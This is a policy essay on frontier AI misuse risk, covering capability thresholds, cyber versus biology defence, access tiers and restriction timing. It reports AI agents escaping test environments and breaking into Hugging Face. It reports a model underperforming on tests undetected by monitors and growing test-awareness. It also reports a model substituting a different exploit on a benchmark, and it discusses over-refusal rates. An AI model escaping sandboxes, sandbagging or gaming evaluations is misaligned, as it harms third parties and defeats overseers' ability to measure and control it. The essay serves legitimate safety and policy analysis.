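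There had been signs since May, when agents started leaving one another messages in the same internal service. An alert on June 27 led staff to the unusual activity, but they decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI shut down the compromised service on July 5 after an outage, then resumed security tests on July 7, the day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behavior. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings.

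Fortune (2026) points out that this wasn't the first escape. The Council on Foreign Relations describes an earlier one in which Mythos got out of its test environment, connected to the internet and posted details of how it had done so.

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments for such failures and argues that security standards from years ago would have prevented them. OpenAI's account partly supports this, since many of its agents shared the same login details. But the agents also found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. Weak precautions made the break-in easier, but an ordinary model might not have got out of the same environment.

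Nobody meant to harm Hugging Face, so the incident isn't misuse in the sense used here, and it would count as zero in the table above, where all harm starts with a user who attempts it. Yet it is one of the best examples of danger being concentrated in the most advanced models, because the unreleased model did most of the damage. Rules about which customers may use a model wouldn't have stopped it. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

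In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Staff sometimes use unreleased models with fewer safeguards, and a dishonest employee could misuse one. Few people have this access, so it adds little to total misuse, but it may make the worst case much worse. The developer may also not know what the model can do, because some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available, as Pilz and colleagues warn.

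### After open-weight models caught up

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, many people predicted severe harm if such a model got into the wrong hands. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states had it. Anthropic warned that the spread of such abilities could severely harm economies, public safety and national security. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thought attackers would have new exploits for nearly all software, and predicted chaos.

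In late August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in some tests of building exploits. That same week, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Pacifici, 2026).

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objected to the warnings from the start. His article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* did accept that the threat to computer systems was more tangible than earlier fears about open-weight models. In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He thought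 there would have been more attacks, but expected existing trends to speed up rather than a sudden jump in danger.

A run of critical flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". The best known was PHP2Shell, in the programming language PHP, which an estimated 70% of websites use. On October 30, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. He also gave more credit to people who had warned of instability without predicting catastrophe. He pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. For example, someone who can break into Firefox through a malicious page still has to get people to visit it.

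October's events are weaker evidence about open-weight models than they first appear. Reported hacks increased, but much of the news was about disclosures of critical flaws, which defenders can repair once they know about them. A disclosure also doesn't show whether the finder used an open-weight model. Lambert wrote that the chaos had so far been confined to companies that run large digital products, and he took reports of strained emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. News of a suspected theft of billions of dollars at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance arrived while he was writing, but he noted that the industry has a very long history of hacks.

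The lack of known attacks using GLM-5.3 in the weeks before October doesn't settle the question either. A criminal who runs the model privately leaves no records with a developer, so an attack may never be publicly linked to it. Lambert's claim was also about April, whereas GLM-5.3 came out in August. By then, defenders had used Mythos Preview for more than four months and fixed many flaws, including hundreds in Firefox. An open-weight Mythos released in April would have reached attackers before defenders had done any of that work.

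The most dire predictions still look wrong, if they meant that a publicly available model this good would quickly cause a disaster. Predictions of a costly and stressful period have been more accurate. People on both sides have a stake in the debate, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete with open-weight developers and Lambert has long defended open models. He also says he isn't a security expert.

### Why software is easier to protect than people

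Whether a better model makes the world more dangerous depends partly on the *offence-defence balance*, which compares how much attackers and defenders must invest to succeed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the idea to military studies and credits Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe with applying it to cybersecurity in 2019. They asked what happens when both sides become more capable at once.

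Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find a share a of them, and defenders independently find and fix a share d. Attackers are left with 100 × a × (1 − d) flaws that they can use. If better tools help both sides equally, the number first rises and then falls:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

At first, attackers gain because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later, defenders find nearly everything, and War on the Rocks describes an end point where nothing is left to exploit. It also matters which side gets a model first. If defenders have already found 90% of the flaws when attackers can find only 10%, attackers are left with 1% of the flaws.

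In real software, developers keep adding new flaws, and AI helps them write more code for others to attack. But if attackers and defenders use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders. Leading developers can also afford to run many more copies of a model than most attackers can.

The formula also assumes that everyone installs the fixes. If each side finds 90 of 100 flaws, an attacker can use nine of them against an updated machine but all 90 against an outdated one. So a hospital with old computers may become less safe while a large technology company becomes safer. Saxe told ChinaTalk that AI has so far favored defenders, but he expects governments to retrain open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi into very powerful cyber weapons.

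Protecting people from disease is harder than protecting software. A software company can test a fix in minutes and send it to millions of machines almost for free, but a new treatment needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. The human body also has no fixed list of flaws that scientists could find and remove. And a disease can spread by itself once someone releases it.

Better AI for defenders may therefore not be enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein predictor that still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker predictor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Novices in the laboratory trials so far have shown no sign of being able to use that advantage, but a trained biologist might be able to.

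A head start is also less useful in biology than in software. Four to seven months is long enough to fix many flaws in a browser, but the first Covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, and most of the world waited much longer for a dose.

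## Can these gains set the thresholds for safeguards?

These gains can partly set the thresholds for safeguards, but so far only in computer security. There, a fairly small rise in test scores recently came with a much larger rise in success against real software, and a developer could require stronger safeguards before a model reaches the scores where success jumps. In biology and trading, nobody has measured enough real results to know where such a jump would be.

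A *capability threshold* is a level of measured ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Ability is one of four things that could trigger them:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Using more than a fixed number of operations in training | Large general models, even before anyone has tested them | Small specialised tools, and abilities that come from better methods or scaffolds |
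| Measured ability | Reaching a certain level in tests | A dangerous ability in a model of any size | Abilities that nobody tested for or that the tests underestimate |
| Rank | Being one of the best models of the day | New models that nobody knows well yet | Last year's dangerous models |
| Added risk | Making harm easier than existing tools already do | Models that change what misusers can do | Risk that builds up in small steps |

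### Compute

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on training compute. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so a compute threshold gives it time to prepare safeguards before a dangerous ability exists. Tests can't give that much warning. But a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide as training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today will take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. The EU's rules partly allow for this, because the Commission can also designate a model below the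 threshold as posing systemic risk.

OpenAI keeps two documents for this reason. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties and uses the legal compute thresholds. Its older framework sets the company's own rules and doesn't depend on those thresholds.

### Levels of ability

That older document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert create a new threat, or do all the engineering without human help.

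Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also addresses who would gain from a model. The level Anthropic applies to Mythos 5.1 as a precaution concerns people with basic technical training. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out Critical Capability Levels and early-warning tests meant to give notice before a model reaches one.

All three frameworks describe what a model could help someone do, which is more relevant than its size. But a description like "meaningfully help a novice" doesn't specify which test score should cause concern. The company decides that, and it also wants to sell the model. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

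### Rank

Suppose a law required safeguards only for models that score within 10% of the best. Mythos Preview led on ExploitGym in the spring, but GPT-6 Cyber's reported score in November was nearly three times as high. Even if different test conditions explain part of that gap, Mythos Preview would no longer need safeguards under this law, though it could still build every exploit it built in the spring.

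Rank is easier to defend as a way to choose which models to examine first. Government testers can't study every model in depth, and the newest ones are most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before. A rule based on rank also keeps up with progress without new legislation.

An old model can become safer in some ways if defenders fix the flaws it could exploit. Mozilla has fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox since April, so some of the exploits that Mythos Preview could have built then would now fail on an updated computer. A model's rank doesn't measure those fixes. A model that could help someone make a disease wouldn't become safer just because a better one came out.

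### Added risk

A developer can also base its safeguards on how much its model adds to what misusers could do anyway. This trigger is the closest to frontier advantage, and it makes sense for a single decision, because safeguards hinder honest users and give little protection if criminals can download an equally good model. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on Astra, its leading model, could wrongly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

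The risk can add up if every developer reasons this way. Suppose a model needs safeguards only if it raises a misuser's chance of success by more than five percentage points over the best model already available. If ten developers in a row each add four points, the chance rises by 40 points and none of them needs safeguards. One careless company can have the same effect in a single step. If it releases a model without safeguards that gives misusers a 40% chance, every other developer can go up to 45% without safeguards. If the first company's model has open weights, nobody can withdraw it.

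OpenAI's framework leaves some room for this. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The last condition is the hardest to meet honestly, because each company's own adjustment will usually look small.

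Measuring from a fixed starting point would solve much of the problem. If developers compared every model with the tools people had before capable language models, ten successive four-point gains would count as 40 points.

### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI's rating of Astra shows how an ability threshold works. On August 7, 2026, while Astra was still in development, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of ability in security. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, which the company had never given to a model before.

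A model is Critical in security if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thought that exposure to old flaws in training might have inflated the result. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

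The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents, but they offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had built an exploit that escaped a browser's defenses and ran commands on the computer. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

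The security company Irregular was less sure about the best-defended targets. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the company's own laboratory attacks covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether this was enough, and it took the more cautious view that it was.

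OpenAI released Astra to the public on September 3, two days after confirming the rating and 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI added monitoring that could stop the model during a task, and trained the model to refuse more. In tests using prompts designed to bypass safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful security requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also reserved the most advanced security functions for selected users.

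An accident seems to have slowed development more visibly than the threshold did. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused new training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. Those models included GPT-5.6 Sol but not Astra. OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical because it couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. That may well have been true, but most computers aren't hardened, so a model can do serious damage without reaching Critical.

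OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned October release because it did poorly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, according to Reuters (September 2026). So a model can be unfit for release for reasons that an ability threshold doesn't cover. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and OpenAI assessed both it and the new Sol as Critical in security (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

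Another problem is that Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, so the rating can't show how much more dangerous a new model is than Astra was in September. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, is also rated Critical, although it scores 48.5% on ExploitGym and Astra scores 42.4%.

### Drawing a line from a curve

To choose a threshold more systematically, a developer could try several models on both a cheap automatic test and real targets, then plot how often each model succeeds on the real targets against its test score. A few extra points on the test change little where the curve is flat, but could turn an occasional success into a regular one where it is steep. Safeguards should be in place before a model reaches the steep part.

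Chained steps are one reason to expect a steep part, because small gains in accuracy per step become large ones over a whole task.

Published results allow a rough version of this for security, with ExploitGym as the cheap test and Irregular's 226 challenges as the real targets. The ExploitGym scores come from noze's list. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from Irregular's counts.

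| Model | ExploitGym score | Success against real targets | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 15% | 11% to 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 38% | 32% to 45% |

Between Sol and Astra, scores rose 12 points on ExploitGym and 23 points against real targets. The two ranges don't overlap, so luck is unlikely to explain the rise. The curve seems to have been flatter before Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws that Sol found, and concluded that Sol hadn't reached a new threshold.

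The steep part therefore probably begins somewhere between 30% and 42% on ExploitGym. We can't tell where from two measured points, so a cautious developer should assume that it begins at 30%, then move the line down for two reasons:

1. **Measurement error.** ExploitGym has 869 tasks in the version OpenAI used, which makes a score near 30% uncertain by about three points either way. A model that deserves 30% could score 27% by bad luck, so the line moves down to 27%.
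2. **Better scaffolds after release.** Suppose that new software could raise a model's score by a fifth. A model that scores 22.5% today could then reach 27%, so the line moves down to 22.5%.

Sol and Fable 5.1 are above this line, and Astra is far above it. Opus 5 is just below, but a second test could easily put it above. Its developer would be wise to try it on real targets before relying on the result. Under this threshold, Sol would have needed stronger safeguards, which looks sensible after the Hugging Face incident.

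The allowance for scaffolds matters much more than the allowance for chance and is much harder to estimate. GPT-5.5 solved 13% of the tasks in the original two-hour version of ExploitGym. OpenAI reported 25.95% for the same model, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*. It isn't clear why the scores differ, though OpenAI's later tests of Astra limited tokens rather than time. If a change in conditions can double a score, the line should be nearer 14% than 22.5%, and Opus 5 would be well above it.

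Results also differ between targets, which the average doesn't show. Irregular sorts its challenges by expected difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, up from 14% for Sol, but only 30% of the medium ones, up from 15%. A threshold meant to protect poorly defended hospitals should therefore be lower than one meant to protect a browser. The seven hardest targets provide too little data to draw any curve. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

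### When a test wears out

A test stops being useful for a threshold once the best models get nearly everything right. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at its lowest effort setting, so a much better model would get the same score. OpenAI has retired the two security tests it used to identify High models because newer models had mastered them.

A replacement test may be less precise. OpenAI's new version of ExploitBench leaves out flaws that Astra could have seen in training, but it has only 20 flaws, so Astra's score of 39.0% could be off by as much as 21 points either way. A new test also needs its own curve, so developers should run it on older models from both sides of the old threshold to find which new score corresponds to it.

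Safety training can also distort a score. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra got 63% right, below OpenAI's warning line of 80%, and refused many of the other questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose above the line, to 90%. The 63% is better evidence of what an ordinary user gets, but the 90% is safer for setting a threshold because someone may find a way past the refusals.

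A model might also do badly on tests on purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra could underperform undetected when OpenAI told it to, even with monitors reading its reasoning. That doesn't show it would do so unprompted. But Mowshowitz reports that Astra gave more signs of detecting when it was being tested, so low scores may become less reassuring as models improve. Tests on real systems help only if the model can't recognise them as tests.

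### Where such a curve exists

Security has only a partial curve so far. Irregular's challenges use real products without planted flaws, but they are run in a laboratory, so they don't measure how often an attack would succeed against a company whose staff notice and respond. Adding more models to the curve would also show whether Sol and Astra are typical.

Biology has many test scores but almost no laboratory results. OpenAI uses four written tests to decide whether a model is High, and sets most of its warning lines at the score that beats 80% of experts. Astra reached the warning line on three of the four tests when refusals counted as successes. OpenAI thinks two of those tests may no longer be informative, and says laboratory studies could still change its conclusion. A model that reaches these lines answers questions better than most experts, but nobody knows whether success in the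 laboratory rises steeply at that point.

Hong and colleagues' trial gives one point on the missing curve, for novices using the models of mid-2025. Finding where that curve is steep would require a similar but larger trial for each of several models.

The thresholds for Critical rely even more on opinion. OpenAI uses four tests of how well a model can predict the results of biological experiments, and Astra fell short on all of them. For three of the tests, OpenAI says that setting a threshold is difficult and that it partly relied on a survey of 14 outside experts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes newer tests, including one in which the model carries out simulated laboratory work. This is closer to real laboratory work, but it still doesn't show whether the experiment would have worked.

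For now, developers therefore need to set thresholds for biology based on caution. If they waited for a full curve, a disaster might be the first clear evidence that part of it is steep.

Trading has no public curve, and it isn't clear what purpose one would serve. General test scores haven't predicted trading profits, and a profitable trade usually isn't misuse. Developers could adapt the security curve to smart contract theft by measuring how much money a model can steal.

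### Should the scaffold count?

Some people object that developers are testing the wrong thing. A model doesn't attack a network by itself, because it needs software, called a scaffold or harness, to give it tools and divide up the work. MindFort, which makes an automated system for testing websites' security, tells readers to treat its results as "harness scores, not model scores". AISLE's results showed that a cheap model in a good scaffold can find flaws it would miss alone. On this view, a threshold for models could let through a dangerous combination of model and scaffold while burdening a model that is harmless in ordinary use.

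The objection is right about how to test. Irregular already runs its challenges with several scaffolds and reports the best result, which is more useful than an average for setting a threshold. A company that sells a complete hacking system should also test that system, however the model inside it is rated.

But thresholds still need to apply to the model, not just the scaffold. A developer has to decide on safeguards before it knows what scaffolds other people will write, and it can put refusals and monitoring into its model but not into those scaffolds. The model also matters a great deal when the scaffold stays the same. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that, with the same scaffold, GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 Linux flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166.

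A developer needs a larger margin if it can't tighten a model's safeguards after release. If a new scaffold makes a closed model more dangerous than expected, the developer can retest it and tighten its safeguards that day. The developer of an open-weight model can't, and other people can train the model further as well as build software around it. GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's security version of GPT-5.5, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, almost 14 points more than the ordinary version. That difference is bigger than the one between Sol and Astra, so an open-weight model that looks safely below the steep part at release could be well into it after someone retrains it.

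## Should these gains decide who may use which model?

These gains should decide who may use which model only for a few tasks and for a short time. While only the best models can build exploits against well-defended software, giving defenders access first lets them repair flaws before attackers can use the same models. This reason no longer applies once anyone can download an equally good model, and it never applied to most of what people do with frontier models. In biology, it makes more sense to base access on who the user is and what they want to do.

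An *access tier* is a class of users who may use a particular model, or some of its functions, after a certain level of checking. By late 2026, the three leading American developers all had some form of access tier for security work.

### The tiers in late 2026

Anthropic first limited access to Mythos Preview to selected partners. About 50 joined Project Glasswing in April 2026 and used the model to look for flaws in their own software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic looked for organisations where an attack would do the most damage, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands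 Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

A week later Anthropic released its next model in two versions, Fable 5 for everyone and the less restricted Mythos 5 for Glasswing members.

In October Anthropic opened applications for three tiers of access, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes. The tiers cover new Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, so a person's tier depends more on what they do with a model than on which model they use. Glasswing members move into the top tier.

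OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red, which OpenAI ties more closely to the model. Blue users, for example, get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on Astra or the GPT-6.2 models. GPT-6 Cyber requires Red and a further approval.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business verification, secure login | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real |
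| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of past security work, background checks, company-controlled devices | Building exploits, and attacking systems with the owner's permission to test them |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | In-depth review together with the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
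| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business verification, plus a physical security key for individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Building exploits and authorised attacks, with specialised models |
| Google, Fairwind Program | Organisations | Secure login, and records of which employees use the model | Malware analysis and simulated attacks, for defense or academic research |

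Some of these checks are weaker than they look, because Anthropic verifies who an applicant is but relies on organisations to vouch for their own controls, such as background checks. Both companies also rely on monitoring after approval. Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do, and it bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

Google restricted access to its newest model only briefly. Koray Kavukcuoglu announced the model on September 30 in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and Google at first withheld it from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On October 13, Kavukcuoglu announced that everyone could use it. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets separate, continuing conditions for organisations that use Gemini for security work.

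### What the US government decides

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating what it described as a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The same month, the administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after Anthropic unveiled them. Anthropic had no immediate way to verify users' identities, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*.

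Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The government knew who these users were, which helps explain why Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had stronger safeguards. On the same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol at first. There were about 20, and OpenAI didn't name any, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

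Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The argument is persuasive. A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it sells something. No law required OpenAI to get permission, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic and had good reason to treat a request as mandatory.

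Under an ordinary licensing law, the criteria would at least be public and companies could appeal. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The security expert Alex Stamos, who works for an AI security company, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw any factual basis for the action that took Fable offline. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework as of early November.

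The US government also has a continuing role in the tiers. Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations at launch, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the company was coordinating with the government to add others, including foreign ones. One reasonable argument for this is that officials may know about threats that a company doesn't. But it means a hospital in another country may depend on the US government for access to the best defensive tools.

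### What a head start buys

In 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, proposed thinking of the time before an ability spreads as an *adaptation buffer*. She argued that society can't forever keep a dangerous ability from spreading, and should use the delay to prepare. Lawfare has published a similar argument that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on strengthening their systems.

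Glasswing's early results show how hard it is to use the buffer well. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, with these results:

- Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical.
- People had checked 1,752 of those. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as high or critical.
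- Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers.
- Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or about one in seven.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives several reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were recent, and some projects may have fixed flaws without announcing it. But maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

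In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the figures suspicious and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic says publishing the details before users install the fixes would help attackers. That is a good reason for a delay, but nobody else can check the total of 10,000 until the details come out.

A more encouraging result may be that in three weeks, companies used Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. We don't know how serious these were, so the number isn't directly comparable with the 75. But a company that finds a flaw in its own software can repair it, while an outsider with a better model has to write a report and wait for a volunteer to read it.

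**A fix counts as part of the head start only if users have installed it by the time attackers catch up.** Suppose the lag is L months, each flaw takes D months to get from discovery to an installed fix, and the slowest stage of the work can handle c flaws a month. The number of flaws fixed in time is then

c × (L − D).

In a hypothetical case, the lag is six months. Checking and reporting a flaw takes two weeks, writing the patch takes another two, and users need two months to install it, so D is three months. Defenders find 1,000 serious flaws a month, but maintainers can repair only 300. After six months, defenders have found 6,000 flaws and users are safe from 900 of them.

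| Change to the example | Flaws fixed in time |
|---|---|
| No change | 900 |
| Defenders find twice as many flaws | 900 |
| Maintainers can repair twice as many | 1,800 |
| Users install fixes in one month instead of two | 1,200 |
| The lag is seven months | 1,200 |
| The lag is four months | 300 |

The numbers are invented, but the last two rows use the ends of AISI's range for the lag in security. Cutting the lag by a third, from six months to four, removes two thirds of the benefit, because the earliest fixes take three months to reach users. A better model also adds nothing here if it finds more flaws without speeding up the repairs.

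On these assumptions, a very short restriction protects almost no software. The restriction on Argon lasted 13 days, less than the average time it takes to write a patch for a serious open-source flaw. Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 was about as short, and the company used it for safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks can still be long enough to test a model's safeguards, or for a few large companies to fix an urgent problem in systems they run themselves.

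The formula is too strict about late fixes, which still help because attackers won't use every flaw on the first day. It is also too generous, because published patches help attackers too, as the Firefox exploits showed. More fixes can therefore mean more danger for people who install them late.

### When should a tier end?

There are two dates to set, one for letting in the remaining defenders and one for dropping the restriction altogether.

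Defenders need access well before attackers catch up. If defenders take three months to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes, and attackers are six months behind, defenders need access by the end of month three to finish even their first repairs. If attackers are four months behind, defenders need it by the end of month one.

Anthropic missed this date for most defenders. In June it expected many other companies to have models as good as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came close in less than three. Most security teams could not apply for direct use of a Mythos model until October, more than a month later. In the meantime, vetted users could get Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5 inside its code-scanning product, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains.

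For the second date, let A be the harm that misusers would do each month if the model were open to everyone, and s the share of that harm the restriction prevents. Let B be what honest users lose each month because they can't use the model. The restriction is worth keeping while

s × A > B.

Suppose A is $100 million a month and B is $20 million. If nobody else offers an equally good model, the restriction might prevent 90% of the harm, for a net benefit of $70 million a month. Once misusers can download a substitute, it might prevent only 10%, for a net loss of $10 million a month. The restriction should have ended when s fell to 20%, where the value of the harm prevented equaled the restriction's cost.

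The greater the expected harm, the smaller the share of it a restriction has to prevent to be worthwhile. If the expected harm were $5 billion a month and honest users still lost $20 million a month, the restriction would break even by preventing 0.4% of the harm. A restricted-access tier for the most dangerous biology could therefore reasonably outlast one for hacking, even after open-weight models have caught up on written tests.

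Nobody knows A or s precisely, so a developer needs a practical test instead. It could retest the best open-weight model every few months on the tasks that justified the tier, and drop the restriction for any task where that model does about as well as the restricted one. A single matching score shouldn't be enough, since GLM-5.3 still trails on long attacks. The developer should also apply the test to each restricted model separately. If it always restricts its newest model, the tier will continue indefinitely, even though the reason for restricting each older model eventually goes away.

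### Biology: the same question from different people

In security, restricting access to frontier models mostly gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. Biology has no equivalent of a software update, so the main purpose of restricting access there is to separate legitimate researchers from everyone else.

BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts from SecureBio, tests how well models' safeguards do this. Biologists with PhDs wrote the prompts and sorted them into three classes:

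- *Catastrophe Avoidance* covers a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks models should restrict.
- *Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern* covers topics that could be risky but that verified researchers should be able to ask about.
- *Related Biology* covers harmless questions and some close to the boundary, which everyone should be able to ask.

For an ordinary user, a model should refuse the first two classes and answer the third. On October 29, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the prompts it should have refused, but answered only 37.3% of those it should have answered. A week later it answered 56.7% of the prompts it should have answered, and still refused nearly all of those it should have refused. The change came from the filters around the model, which suggests that better filters can prevent much of the overblocking without letting dangerous requests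 through.

xAI's Grok 4.7 had the opposite problem. It answered 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts, but its refusals of hazardous ones fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80%.

If ten of 10,000 requests like BioTIER's were hazardous and the rest harmless, then at the November rates Opus 5.5 would stop about ten hazardous requests and Grok 4.7 about eight. Opus 5.5 would also block about 4,100 more harmless requests than Grok 4.7. Ordinary users would see far fewer blocks, because most real biology questions are much further from the boundary than BioTIER's. If one of the two extra hazardous requests that Opus 5.5 stops could lead to an epidemic, the extra blocking may be worth it, but it would still waste a lot of researchers' time.

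A better filter can't fully solve this, because the right answer to a question in the middle class depends on who is asking. That is a good argument for checking users. By November, life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2 through a verification program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In *Trusted access for biology research*, OpenAI asks applicants to show their identity, their affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.

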